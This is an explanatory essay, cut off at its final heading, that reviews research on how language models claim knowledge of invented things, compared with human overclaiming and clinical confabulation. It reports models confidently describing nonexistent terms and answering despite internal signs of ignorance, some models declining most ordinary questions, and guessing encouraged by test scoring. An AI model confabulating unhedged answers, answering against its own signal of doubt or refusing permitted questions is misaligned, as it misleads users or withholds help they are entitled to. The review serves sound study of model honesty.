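The Dunning–Kruger effect is about how people judge their overall ability. Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested students on humour, grammar and logic. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, but thought they were at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice their mistakes.

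Critics point out that the same pattern can appear when unskilled people are no worse at judging themselves than anyone else. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did, and everyone guesses they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, will overestimate themselves by some 50 points. The top quarter, who average about the 88th, will underestimate themselves by just over 20. A graph of this would look much like the original. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) analyzed the intelligence scores of 929 people with methods that avoid this problem and found little sign of the effect. But Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) found in large samples that low scorers were somewhat worse at telling whether their answers were right. The effect is probably real for some tasks but smaller than the original graph suggests.

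### Patients who confabulate

Some people with brain damage have much more severe trouble noticing that their memories are false. Clinical confabulation can follow damage to the frontal lobes, and it also occurs in Korsakoff's syndrome, which results from a lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks might say that he was at the office yesterday. He believes this and gains nothing by saying it, and he may try to leave for a meeting.

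Neurologists distinguish provoked confabulations, which patients produce when questioned, from spontaneous ones, which they produce unprompted. Provoked confabulations are less specific to patients, since healthy people make similar errors when their memories are weak.

Memory loss alone does not explain confabulation, because many people with severe amnesia simply say that they can't remember. Koriat and Goldsmith cite evidence that monitoring is impaired in Korsakoff patients and in patients with frontal damage. In the Korsakoff study, Shimamura and Squire (1986) found that other patients with amnesia had a normal feeling of knowing. A person can therefore lose much of their memory and still tell what is missing.

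Researchers disagree about what goes wrong. Armin Schnider and colleagues argue that the brain normally keeps memories that have nothing to do with the present out of awareness, and that in these patients it fails to. In one of their tests, patients looked through a series of pictures and pointed out any that appeared twice. When the researchers later ran the test again with the same pictures, patients who confabulated spontaneously kept identifying pictures as repeats when they had seen them before only in the earlier run, mistaking real memories of that run for memories of the current one.

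Morris Moscovitch and others put more weight on searching and checking, arguing that frontal damage makes patients worse at finding the right event in memory and at rejecting a wrong one. They point out that some patients also confabulate about historical events, which is hard to explain as a mix-up between past and present in their own lives. Healthy people also recall wrong things but usually reject them, so some failure of checking seems likely under either explanation, whether it happens before or after the memory reaches awareness.

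Healthy people give more false answers when they are pressed to answer. Koriat and Goldsmith review experiments in which researchers told people to hold back less when recalling a list. People reported more words, but most of the additional ones were wrong. Forced answers can also become false memories. Zaragoza and colleagues (2001) showed people a film and then made them answer questions about things that had not happened in it. A week later, some remembered their invented answers as part of the film, especially if the interviewer had told them that those answers were right.

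The evidence that pressure drives confabulation in patients is weaker. According to an old theory, patients make things up to fill embarrassing gaps in their memory. Schnider and colleagues (1996) tested this by asking patients with amnesia about people, places and objects that do not exist, much as in an overclaiming questionnaire. Patients who confabulated spontaneously were no more likely than the others to invent an answer. The study was small, but it suggests that a patient can admit he has never heard of an invented town and still wrongly insist that he is late for work.

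## Do language models claim to know things that do not exist?

The most direct way to find out is to give a model the questionnaire that psychologists give to people. Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, included the Over-Claiming Questionnaire in a set of psychological tests for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at Sandia National Laboratories because she thought it might capture the model's tendency to give false information. The model got a perfect score on two consecutive days, so she dropped the questionnaire.

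We can't conclude from this that GPT-3.5 recognized the limits of its knowledge. Some of the foils had been in print since 2004, so its training data may have identified "cholarine" as a fake. Speed did not consider this a major concern, because many of her tests are hard to find. But even a model that had never been trained on the list would have an advantage over a student, since most of the real items probably appear many times in its training data. Respondents also give only ratings, so the model had no chance to make up an explanation.

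In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues kept the rating format but used the made-up names of 200 bacteria as foils. Some were obvious fakes, such as "Blue Apple", while others looked real, such as "Escherichia phantasmus", which joins a real genus to an invented species. They asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each as limited, intermediate or extensive. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of cases, and the weakest did so in about 65%. If claims of limited knowledge count too, the range is roughly 0.5% to 92%, but one of the three versions of the question gave models no way to say they knew nothing.

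### Sixty thousand invented terms

Models do worse when they have to explain something. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested this with 62,411 invented phrases, which a program assembled from pieces of real ones. For technical terms, the program joined parts of two words and put the result into an existing term. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For names of events, creative works and places, it combined a common pattern with a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner".

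The researchers then searched for each phrase in Dolma, a collection of web pages, books, papers and code containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and discarded any phrase that appeared there. This left 36,901 terms, most of them medical, and 25,510 names. Two English speakers rated a sample and found the invented phrases about as plausible as rare real ones, although the invented names were less specific.

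A phrase can be missing from Dolma and still make sense. For example, a doctor could reasonably take the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" to mean skin inflammation caused by levamisole, a real drug. A model counts as abstaining if it offers this reading as a guess, and as hallucinating if it presents it as an established meaning.

Jung and Gonen asked the models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or happened. Because the things were invented, the researchers didn't need to check the answers against facts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only classified each answer as an abstention or as treating the thing as real. On a sample of 120 answers, Gemini agreed with human judges at least as well as the judges agreed with one another.

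They tested 21 models, six of them on the full set. These six are small, widely used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The table shows the percentage of answers that treated the invented thing as real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
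| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| All six | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 25.1 |

### Asking whether it exists and asking what it means

On average, the models explained invented things about twice as often (33.4%) as they said such things exist (16.2%). Gemma 3 raises both averages, but the ratio is similar without it (22.8% and 10.2%). Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to make something up when the question presupposes that the thing exists.

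Presupposition can't be the whole explanation. Asking when something originated also presupposes that it exists, yet Llama 3.1 gave a date for only 1.4% of the invented things, compared with the 10.0% it accepted as real when asked directly. How easily a model can produce an answer seems to matter too. The words in "hemophilia lymphoma" suggest a meaning but not a date. Jung and Gonen also asked how some terms got their names, what they are used for and how they relate to other concepts. These questions allow many plausible answers, and they led to more made-up answers than questions about dates and places.

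The size of the gap also depends on the kind of item. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 2.8% of a sample of invented terms as real but explained 35.0% of them, so it explained many terms that it rejected when asked about them directly. It accepted 29.3% of invented names as real and described 28.6%, so asking directly about names did not lower the error rate.

A model can therefore look much better on one test than on another. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) screened 156 candidate names for ones that Llama 3.3 70B could correctly classify as real or not real. The model got only five wrong, four of which were made up. In *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the same model treated invented things as real 41% of the time when asked to describe them. The two tests used different names, so some of the gap may exist because the invented names in *HalluLens* were harder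 to recognize as fake.

### Larger, reasoning and specialised models

Larger models did not consistently make up fewer answers in Jung and Gonen's tests. The smallest Qwen 3 model they tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave a location for 33% of the invented names. The rate fell to 16% for the model with 14 billion parameters but rose to 43% for the one with 32 billion. Among the Llama models, the rate rose from 4% with 8 billion parameters to 36% with 70 billion.

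Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice that a term is unfamiliar. They did well when asked directly whether invented terms exist, but very badly when asked what the terms mean. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, set to low reasoning effort, accepted 4% of the terms as real but gave explanations for 55%. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 32B were 9% and 67%. Jung and Gonen did not test the same models before and after they were trained to reason, so we can't tell how much of this pattern comes from reasoning.

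More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS, which explained only 41% of the terms at medium effort. But at that setting it often reached its token limit before answering, and the rates count only finished answers. It finished about 80% of its answers about what a term meant and only a quarter of those about where a term came from. If the model was less likely to finish when it was about to make something up, the rates overstate the improvement.

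Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, treated invented medical terms as real 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model. But the medical version of Mistral 7B did worse than the original (76% versus 67%), and so did the legal version on legal terms (90% versus 64%). Courses can also make people more likely to claim to know invented terms from the subject they studied, but the causes may differ, because further training can weaken a model's tendency to abstain without making anything seem more familiar.

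### Recognising foils or just answering less

A model can avoid describing invented things by recognising them or by rarely answering. To see which was happening, Jung and Gonen also asked eight models about common real concepts, which appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Many of the models abstained much more often on invented things than on common ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, which made up the fewest answers in the main test, also tended to abstain on real concepts more often than the other models did.

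The differences between these models therefore seem to come mainly from their criterion, meaning how readily they answer. To compare their sensitivity, we would need to know how often each model answers the same kinds of question about real and invented things. The real things should be about as obscure as the invented ones seem, because even a poor judge can tell "photon" from "entermolecule chemistry". It would also help to repeat the test with instructions that make the models more or less cautious. If two models differ only in criterion, some instruction should make the one that answers more readily match the other's answer rates for both real and invented things.

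Obscure items are a further problem because the model may not know the real ones either. Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates for invented things correlated strongly with those for rare real concepts (.76) but only weakly with those for common ones (.32). They take this as evidence that invented things can stand in for rare ones in tests. The result also means that abstaining on a real concept is not always a mistake. A test of monitoring should compare what the model knows with what it doesn't know, which includes some real things.

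Bang and colleagues asked 13 models short factual questions based on Wikipedia and recorded how often each one declined to answer. They also asked the models to describe invented animals, plants, bacteria, medicines, businesses, events and products. Another model judged whether each answer treated the thing as real, and it agreed with human judges about 95% of the time. We can roughly calculate d′ and c from these data if we count an attempt at a Wikipedia question as a claim about a real item, and a description of an invented thing as a claim about a foil. These are the results for five of the models.

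| Model | Real questions attempted | Invented things accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | 42.3% | 1.93 | −0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43.2% | 6.9% | 1.31 | +0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0% | 40.8% | 1.07 | −0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.2% | 86.4% | 0.32 | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.9% | 13.2% | 0.16 | +1.04 |

Llama 3.1 8B accepted invented things much less often than GPT-4o did, but it also declined to answer 83% of the questions about real things, so its low rate comes mostly from declining often. GPT-4o answered nearly all the questions about real things and accepted invented things much less often than real ones. Llama 3.1 405B also declined often, but it distinguished real things from invented ones far better than Llama 3.1 8B did.

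The exact values of d′ deserve limited weight, because naming the flute player on an album is a different task from describing a plant. Attempted answers were also not always correct. GPT-4o was wrong on 45% of the Wikipedia questions it attempted.

All 13 models accepted invented species and medicines more often than invented businesses, events and products. For GPT-4o, the rates were 66% and 19%. This may be because there are so many obscure species that not having heard of one is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The way the researchers made the names may also have mattered. They recombined parts of real names for the species and medicines, and used language models to generate the rest.

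Scoring also affects the results. The Gemma models refused to give information about any medicine, real or not, so they scored well on invented medicines without recognising them as invented. A Claude model described an invented plant as native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently say. Bang and colleagues mention this as an example of Claude's caution, even though the model had accepted that the plant existed.

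### Models make up similar answers

In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), different models agreed surprisingly often about things that don't exist, which suggests that their made-up answers were not random guesses. The researchers had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion, and mark one of four options as correct. One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". Other models then answered each question without seeing which option its writer had marked.

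The models chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. When the first model wrote a paragraph about its invented concept before writing the question, the others chose the marked option 86% of the time, even though they never saw the paragraph. Three AI researchers who tried 340 of the questions did much worse than the models.

Some of the answers could be guessed from the wording. For most models, the option marked correct was the longest in over half of the questions based on a paragraph. But always choosing the longest option would not have scored 86%. Several older models scored close to chance, while two newer ones scored well even before being trained to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that models learn these shared patterns from the text they are first trained on.

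Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is true. Someone who checks a suspicious claim by asking a second chatbot may get the same made-up answer.

The researchers told models to answer with only the letter of an option, so choosing one does not show that a model believed the Zorban faith exists. The researchers therefore added a fifth option, that the concept does not exist. They also showed models the paragraphs and asked whether the concepts described were real. Models recognised the paragraphs as fiction much more often than they chose the fifth option for questions based on them. As with the invented terms, many models judged existence more accurately when that was all they had to decide.

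### Newer models

Companies have since trained models that challenge false assumptions more often. BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, tests this with 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Only some involve invented things. Kew's *Can your AI model smell bullsh1t?* lists a "plausible nonexistent framework" among the test's 13 techniques, but others misuse real ideas. The three models that grade each answer agree roughly 80% of the time, according to Arena, a website that compares AI models.

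The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models accepted the nonsense at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Towards the end of that year, new versions of Anthropic's Claude began to challenge more than 70% of the questions. Not all other companies' models did the same. petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* reports that in May 2026 the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 clearly challenged 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted the other 27.

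*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0% for honesty on a separate test of questions with false premises, compared with 76.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This test covers more than invented things, so its results can't be compared directly with the rates for invented terms.

Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports how the model did on difficult real questions without web search. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 0.57, about the same as Mythos 5's. This looks more like a lower criterion for answering than better monitoring of what it knows.

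Many people now use chatbots that search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helps with questions about invented things, since a search that finds nothing gives the chatbot a reason to abstain. It helps less with rare real things, because a search may find a few pages and the model may fill in the rest. Some hospitals and security agencies also can't let a model send their questions to a search engine.

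### Are models worse than people?

When asked to rate their knowledge, the best models overclaim less than students do. The Canadian students claimed some familiarity with 25% of the foils, while the best models in the bacteria test claimed even limited knowledge in only about 0.5% of cases. When the six small models had to produce an answer, they treated invented things as real 7% to 73% of the time. American college students bluffed at rates from 5% to 81% on a 1928 test full of trick questions.

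The similarity of those last two ranges means little, because both depend on the questions. A test writer can raise either rate by choosing more convincing foils, and the same foil may not be equally convincing to students and models. Few students would claim to know "levamisole dermatitis", but a model's training data includes enough medical text for it to guess what the term could mean. The students were also taking a test, while the models were answering ordinary questions as their developers had trained them to.

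Averages across models are also unlike averages across people. We can generalize from a random sample of students to other students, but Jung and Gonen chose their six models because many people use them, and swapping one out could change the average a lot. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to give people and models the same real and invented items, in the same words, and tell both that they may say "I don't know".

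## Can language models tell what they do not know?

When a model explains an invented term, it may contain some internal sign that the term is unfamiliar and answer anyway, or it may contain no such sign. Error rates can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have looked for signs of ignorance inside models, tested whether these signs influence the model's decision to answer or abstain, and checked whether the wording of its answers reflects them. The results can conflict even for a single answer. For example, a model's activations may mark a name as unknown while its reply gives an exact date without hedging.

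### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signs in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between.

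They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, each active on only a few kinds of text. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them worked for all four categories. One feature was active on Michael Jordan, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features for unknown names were also active more often on 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended.

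These features affect whether a model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they changed the model's weights so that it could no longer produce this feature, it declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

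The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Strengthening it made later parts of the network draw less on the name when retrieving facts about it, even if the name was known.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before any training to decline questions. They infer that later training connected refusals to these existing features. If so, a model may distinguish known names from unknown ones even without being trained to admit ignorance.

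### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, traced how these features affected one another, and checked the results by suppressing features in the real model.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something, such as a feature for a familiar name, inhibits the refusal. One reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives Michael Jordan as an example of such a name. The name of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may also be familiar enough to inhibit the refusal, even when the model lacks the fact the user wants.

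This resembles cue familiarity in people, who thought they could recall the answer to a sum because they had often seen its numbers. In both cases, part of the question is familiar but the answer is missing.

The comparison has limits. The arithmetic experiments varied exposure to the numbers separately from knowledge of the answer, but Ferrando and colleagues did not separate the two. If a model can recall several facts about a name, that name usually appeared often in its training data, so the "known" feature could reflect either exposure or knowledge. Also, a person who recognises a name but can't think of the date can still say so after a few seconds, whereas a model that starts its reply with a date has already answered, unless it reasons first.

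We also don't know how common this mechanism is. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Other models may have a weaker default or none. Gemma 3 12B, for example, explained 87% of the invented terms in Jung and Gonen's test.

A later forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, found that several languages share features for familiar names. It also found that the model sometimes got facts wrong in Arabic, confidently placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Strengthening or weakening the features still worked in such cases. A model can therefore recognise a name and still be wrong about the facts it associates with that name.

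### A sign of error in answers the model gave anyway

In another test, Ferrando and colleagues excluded questions the model declined and looked for features in its activations, just before it answered, that distinguished answers that would be wrong from those that would be right. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, they found one that did so moderately well. The feature is also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

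AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this separation. It is the chance that the sign of error is stronger for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect sign would score 1. This feature scored 0.73, so it contained information about errors that the model went on to make.

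Asking the model directly was less useful. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for ones it did not know.

### Does confidence affect whether a model abstains?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested in four phases whether models use such signs to decide whether to answer. They turned 1,000 difficult factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, into multiple-choice questions with four options.

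In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the options. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen option, after using other questions to adjust these probabilities to match its accuracy.

The second phase used the same questions but added abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence in the first phase had been about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question, its wording or the availability of relevant text. The other models behaved similarly, although their abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

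Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about five points, to 69.1%. If the answers it withheld were the same ones it had given in the first phase, about 60% of them were right. In Koriat and Goldsmith's multiple-choice test, students started from almost the same accuracy but gained about 21 points under the mild penalty, while answering a larger share of the questions. The students had different questions and earned money for right answers, but the difference in gains is large.

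GPT-4o may have had the information to choose better which questions to answer. On the separate set of questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If that also held here, about nine in ten of its answers would have been right had it answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident. It may have done worse partly because the instructions falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, which could have led it to abstain for reasons other than doubt about its own answer.

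### Changing the confidence and the threshold

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in its activations between the two sets. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model responded to 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of these questions without intervention, 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence.

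The researchers estimated that about 67% of the effect came from changes in confidence and 26% from changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But they had defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The pattern they added may therefore partly represent a tendency to choose an answer rather than a judgement that the answer is right, in which case it would change abstention rates without changing any judgement of accuracy. Steering the model towards answering also raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93% while lowering its accuracy only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the answers it had been withholding were not much worse than the rest.

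In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but the models did not follow the rule closely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, although under the rule it should have answered.

Under the original instruction, Gemma 3 abstained on less than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then produced 20 rewordings and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Rewording an instruction doesn't give a model more knowledge, so Gemma 3 probably had usable information that it did not use under the first wording. A low abstention rate under one instruction is therefore weak evidence that a model can't abstain.

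### How much information does confidence capture?

A model may seem good at judging its own answers just because the task is easy. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the sensitivity (d′) that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, which is 1 when the confidence ratings reflect all the information used to answer and 0 when they reflect none of it.

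*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from them. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each of at least 10,000 judgements. The efficiency of these ratings ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so they reflected much, but never all, of the available information.

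When the prompt said that one of the two answers carried a high risk, GPT-5 also became less likely to give that answer in all three tasks, and the other two models did so in most cases. But these tasks have little to do with confabulation, because the model was shown every sentence and had only two possible answers.

Meta-d′ does not suit open questions because it requires a choice between two alternatives, as Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. If researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of results, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli instead calculated what share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness is removed by knowing the probability the model assigned to its words.

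On 5,000 trivia questions, this share ranged from 15% for Gemma 2 9B to 30% for the base version of Llama 3 8B. On a second set of questions, it was between 9% and 16% for the four models tested. The base version of Llama 3 did better than the chat version on the trivia questions and slightly worse on the others, so we can't tell from these results whether post-training weakens the signal.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cacioli claimed that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew the claim in July 2026 after finding that the automatic scorer often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence, and had missed 53% of one model's right answers. With corrected scores, Mistral 7B fell from first to third place among the four models.

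### Telling one's own words from the user's

In a long conversation, a model may also need to distinguish its own earlier guesses from facts the user supplied. If it can't, it may later treat a date it invented as something the user said.

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six open models with pairs of words. The user supplied both words in some pairs, and the model made up the second word in others. When asked straight after each pair who had supplied the second word, the models always recognised the words they had made up. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified the source of 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's. Guessing would give 50%.

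Much of this difference came from a bias towards saying that the user had supplied the word. Without feedback, the models attributed about 76% of the user's words to the user, but also about 62% of their own. Feedback after each answer removed the bias and brought accuracy to about 57% for both kinds of word. Sensitivity, calculated from these averages, was about 0.4 without feedback and 0.3 with it, so feedback did not make the models better at telling the words apart. One model lowered the average with feedback because it began to reverse its answers.

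After the delay, confidence did not reliably predict which answers were right once Ranjan and colleagues controlled for the model and the conditions. People also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw.

### What models say about their certainty

Users normally see only the answer, so any doubt has to show in its wording. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out the person or thing the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

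The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. They got 52.0% of these answers wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. The models mentioned the missing information or stated their assumptions in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

Across both versions, the models used a hedge such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56.

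Wrong answers contained hedges about as often when the question was incomplete (27.3%) as when it was complete (22.3%). This is surprising because a missing name is an obvious reason for doubt.

The set-up may have discouraged hedging, since the prompt asked for concise answers and the models ran with little or no reasoning. Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged 17.5%. The wording was hard to judge. The two raters agreed only moderately at first, but agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

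Models convey more about their uncertainty when asked for a numerical rating. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. The ratings had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88. The questions and models differed from those in the hedging study, but the gap in results suggests that models could express doubt that their ordinary answers leave out.

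The ratings are still crude, as each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions and got 79% of those right. Ratings from 0 to 20 were somewhat more informative than ratings from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang also report metacognitive efficiency, but they seem to calculate it in the way Cacioli criticises, so the AUROCs are safer to rely on.

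A model's stated confidence also depends on the role it plays. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, prompted Llama 3, Claude 3 and GPT-4o to answer as an expert or as a layman. The models stated higher confidence as experts, although their accuracy was similar in both roles. They were probably imitating how experts and laymen talk as well as judging their own answers.

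### Are models more overconfident than people?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave people and models yes-or-no questions from the same set and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People got 66% right and thought they had got 70% right. All five models overestimated their accuracy by more than that, o1 from OpenAI by about 20 percentage points and GPT-3.5 by about 60. Greater knowledge doesn't explain why people were less overconfident, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the people.

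When they stated 100% confidence, people were right 81% of the time, about the same as better models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. But for each 10-point drop in confidence, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points, while GPT-4o's and o1's fell by about 25. By these figures, GPT-4o was right only slightly more than half the time when it stated 90% confidence.

This is poor calibration, but it also means small differences in a model's confidence can be informative. A user who knew the pattern could treat 90% as a warning, but most users don't know it. Seeing a model's answers raised people's accuracy by 6 to 7 points but raised their confidence more, and their overconfidence at least doubled.

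The features for unknown names show that models have at least some mechanism for detecting what is missing from their training data, although it may not affect the confidence they state. Sun and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that models have no such mechanism, whereas a person can notice that a question is about Roman history and remember knowing little about it.

Xu and colleagues found that models also adjust their confidence to a task's difficulty less than people do, though this comparison is less direct because the human results came from an earlier study with different questions. In one test, models answered ten questions and then estimated how many they got right. On expert-level physics questions, Claude 3 Sonnet got 24% right, and its estimates were off by 65 percentage points. When it estimated without answering the questions, it was off by 17 points.

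All these models are old now, so the gaps of 20 to 60 points should not be taken as typical of current models. In Dai and Wang's tests, which used different questions, GPT-5.2's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 8 points on average.

### How often does a usable signal go unused?

Bluffing requires some sign of doubt, so it matters how many errors carry one. None of these studies counted them, but we can estimate the number from the AUROCs. Suppose that a share s of wrong answers carries a clear sign of error and that the rest look just like right answers. A clearly marked error always stands out from a right answer, and an unmarked one does so half the time. Then

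AUROC = s + (1 − s)/2

s = 2 × AUROC − 1

If the signs are fainter than this assumes, more of the errors must carry one, so s is a minimum.

| Sign of error | Models | AUROC | Minimum share of errors with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges in ordinary answers | Five open models | 0.56 | 12% |
| Activations before a multiple-choice answer | Gemma 3 27B | 0.59 | 18% |
| "Unknown" feature before an answer | Gemma 2B | 0.73 | 46% |
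| Confidence stated on request | Six models | 0.74–0.88 | 48–76% |
| Probability of the answer's words | Four small models | 0.76–0.85 | 52–70% |
| Probability of the chosen option | GPT-4o | 0.90 | 80% |

The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the questions differ and AUROCs tend to be higher on easier tasks. Only the 46% for Gemma 2B comes from a test designed to find an internal sign in answers that the model gave when it could have declined. In that small, old model, nearly half of the errors about films, songs and cities came with a usable sign, but the model answered anyway. For the other models, many errors carry a sign, but we don't know how often the models answer despite it. The low figure for hedges suggests that they seldom put it into words.

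The sign is not always worth acting on, because a cut-off strict enough to catch most errors would also remove some right answers.

Many errors seem to carry no sign that they are errors. The clearest evidence comes from Gemma 3 27B, whose activations just before the answer barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the activations contained further information about which answers were right that affected abstention, beyond the two measures of confidence, and found almost none (AUROC 0.51). Their questions were hard and had plausible wrong options, much like the deceptive questions on which people confidently chose wrong answers.

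Such errors are evidence against bluffing, because the researchers found no sign inside the model that it lacked the answer. But they looked for simple patterns at one point in the network, so they may have missed some signs.

A model may give a wrong answer without bluffing even when it has an internal sign that it does not know the answer. In Gemma 2B, the "unknown" feature was active before the wrong answers, but post-training may have left it too weakly connected to refusals to prevent those answers.

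## Do language models guess because guessing is rewarded?

Models give many wrong answers despite some internal sign of doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues explain this with a two-part theory. The first part shows that errors appear during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text and before anyone grades it. The second concerns the tests developers use to compare finished models, where a guess may earn a point but saying "I don't know" never does.

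### Errors before any grading

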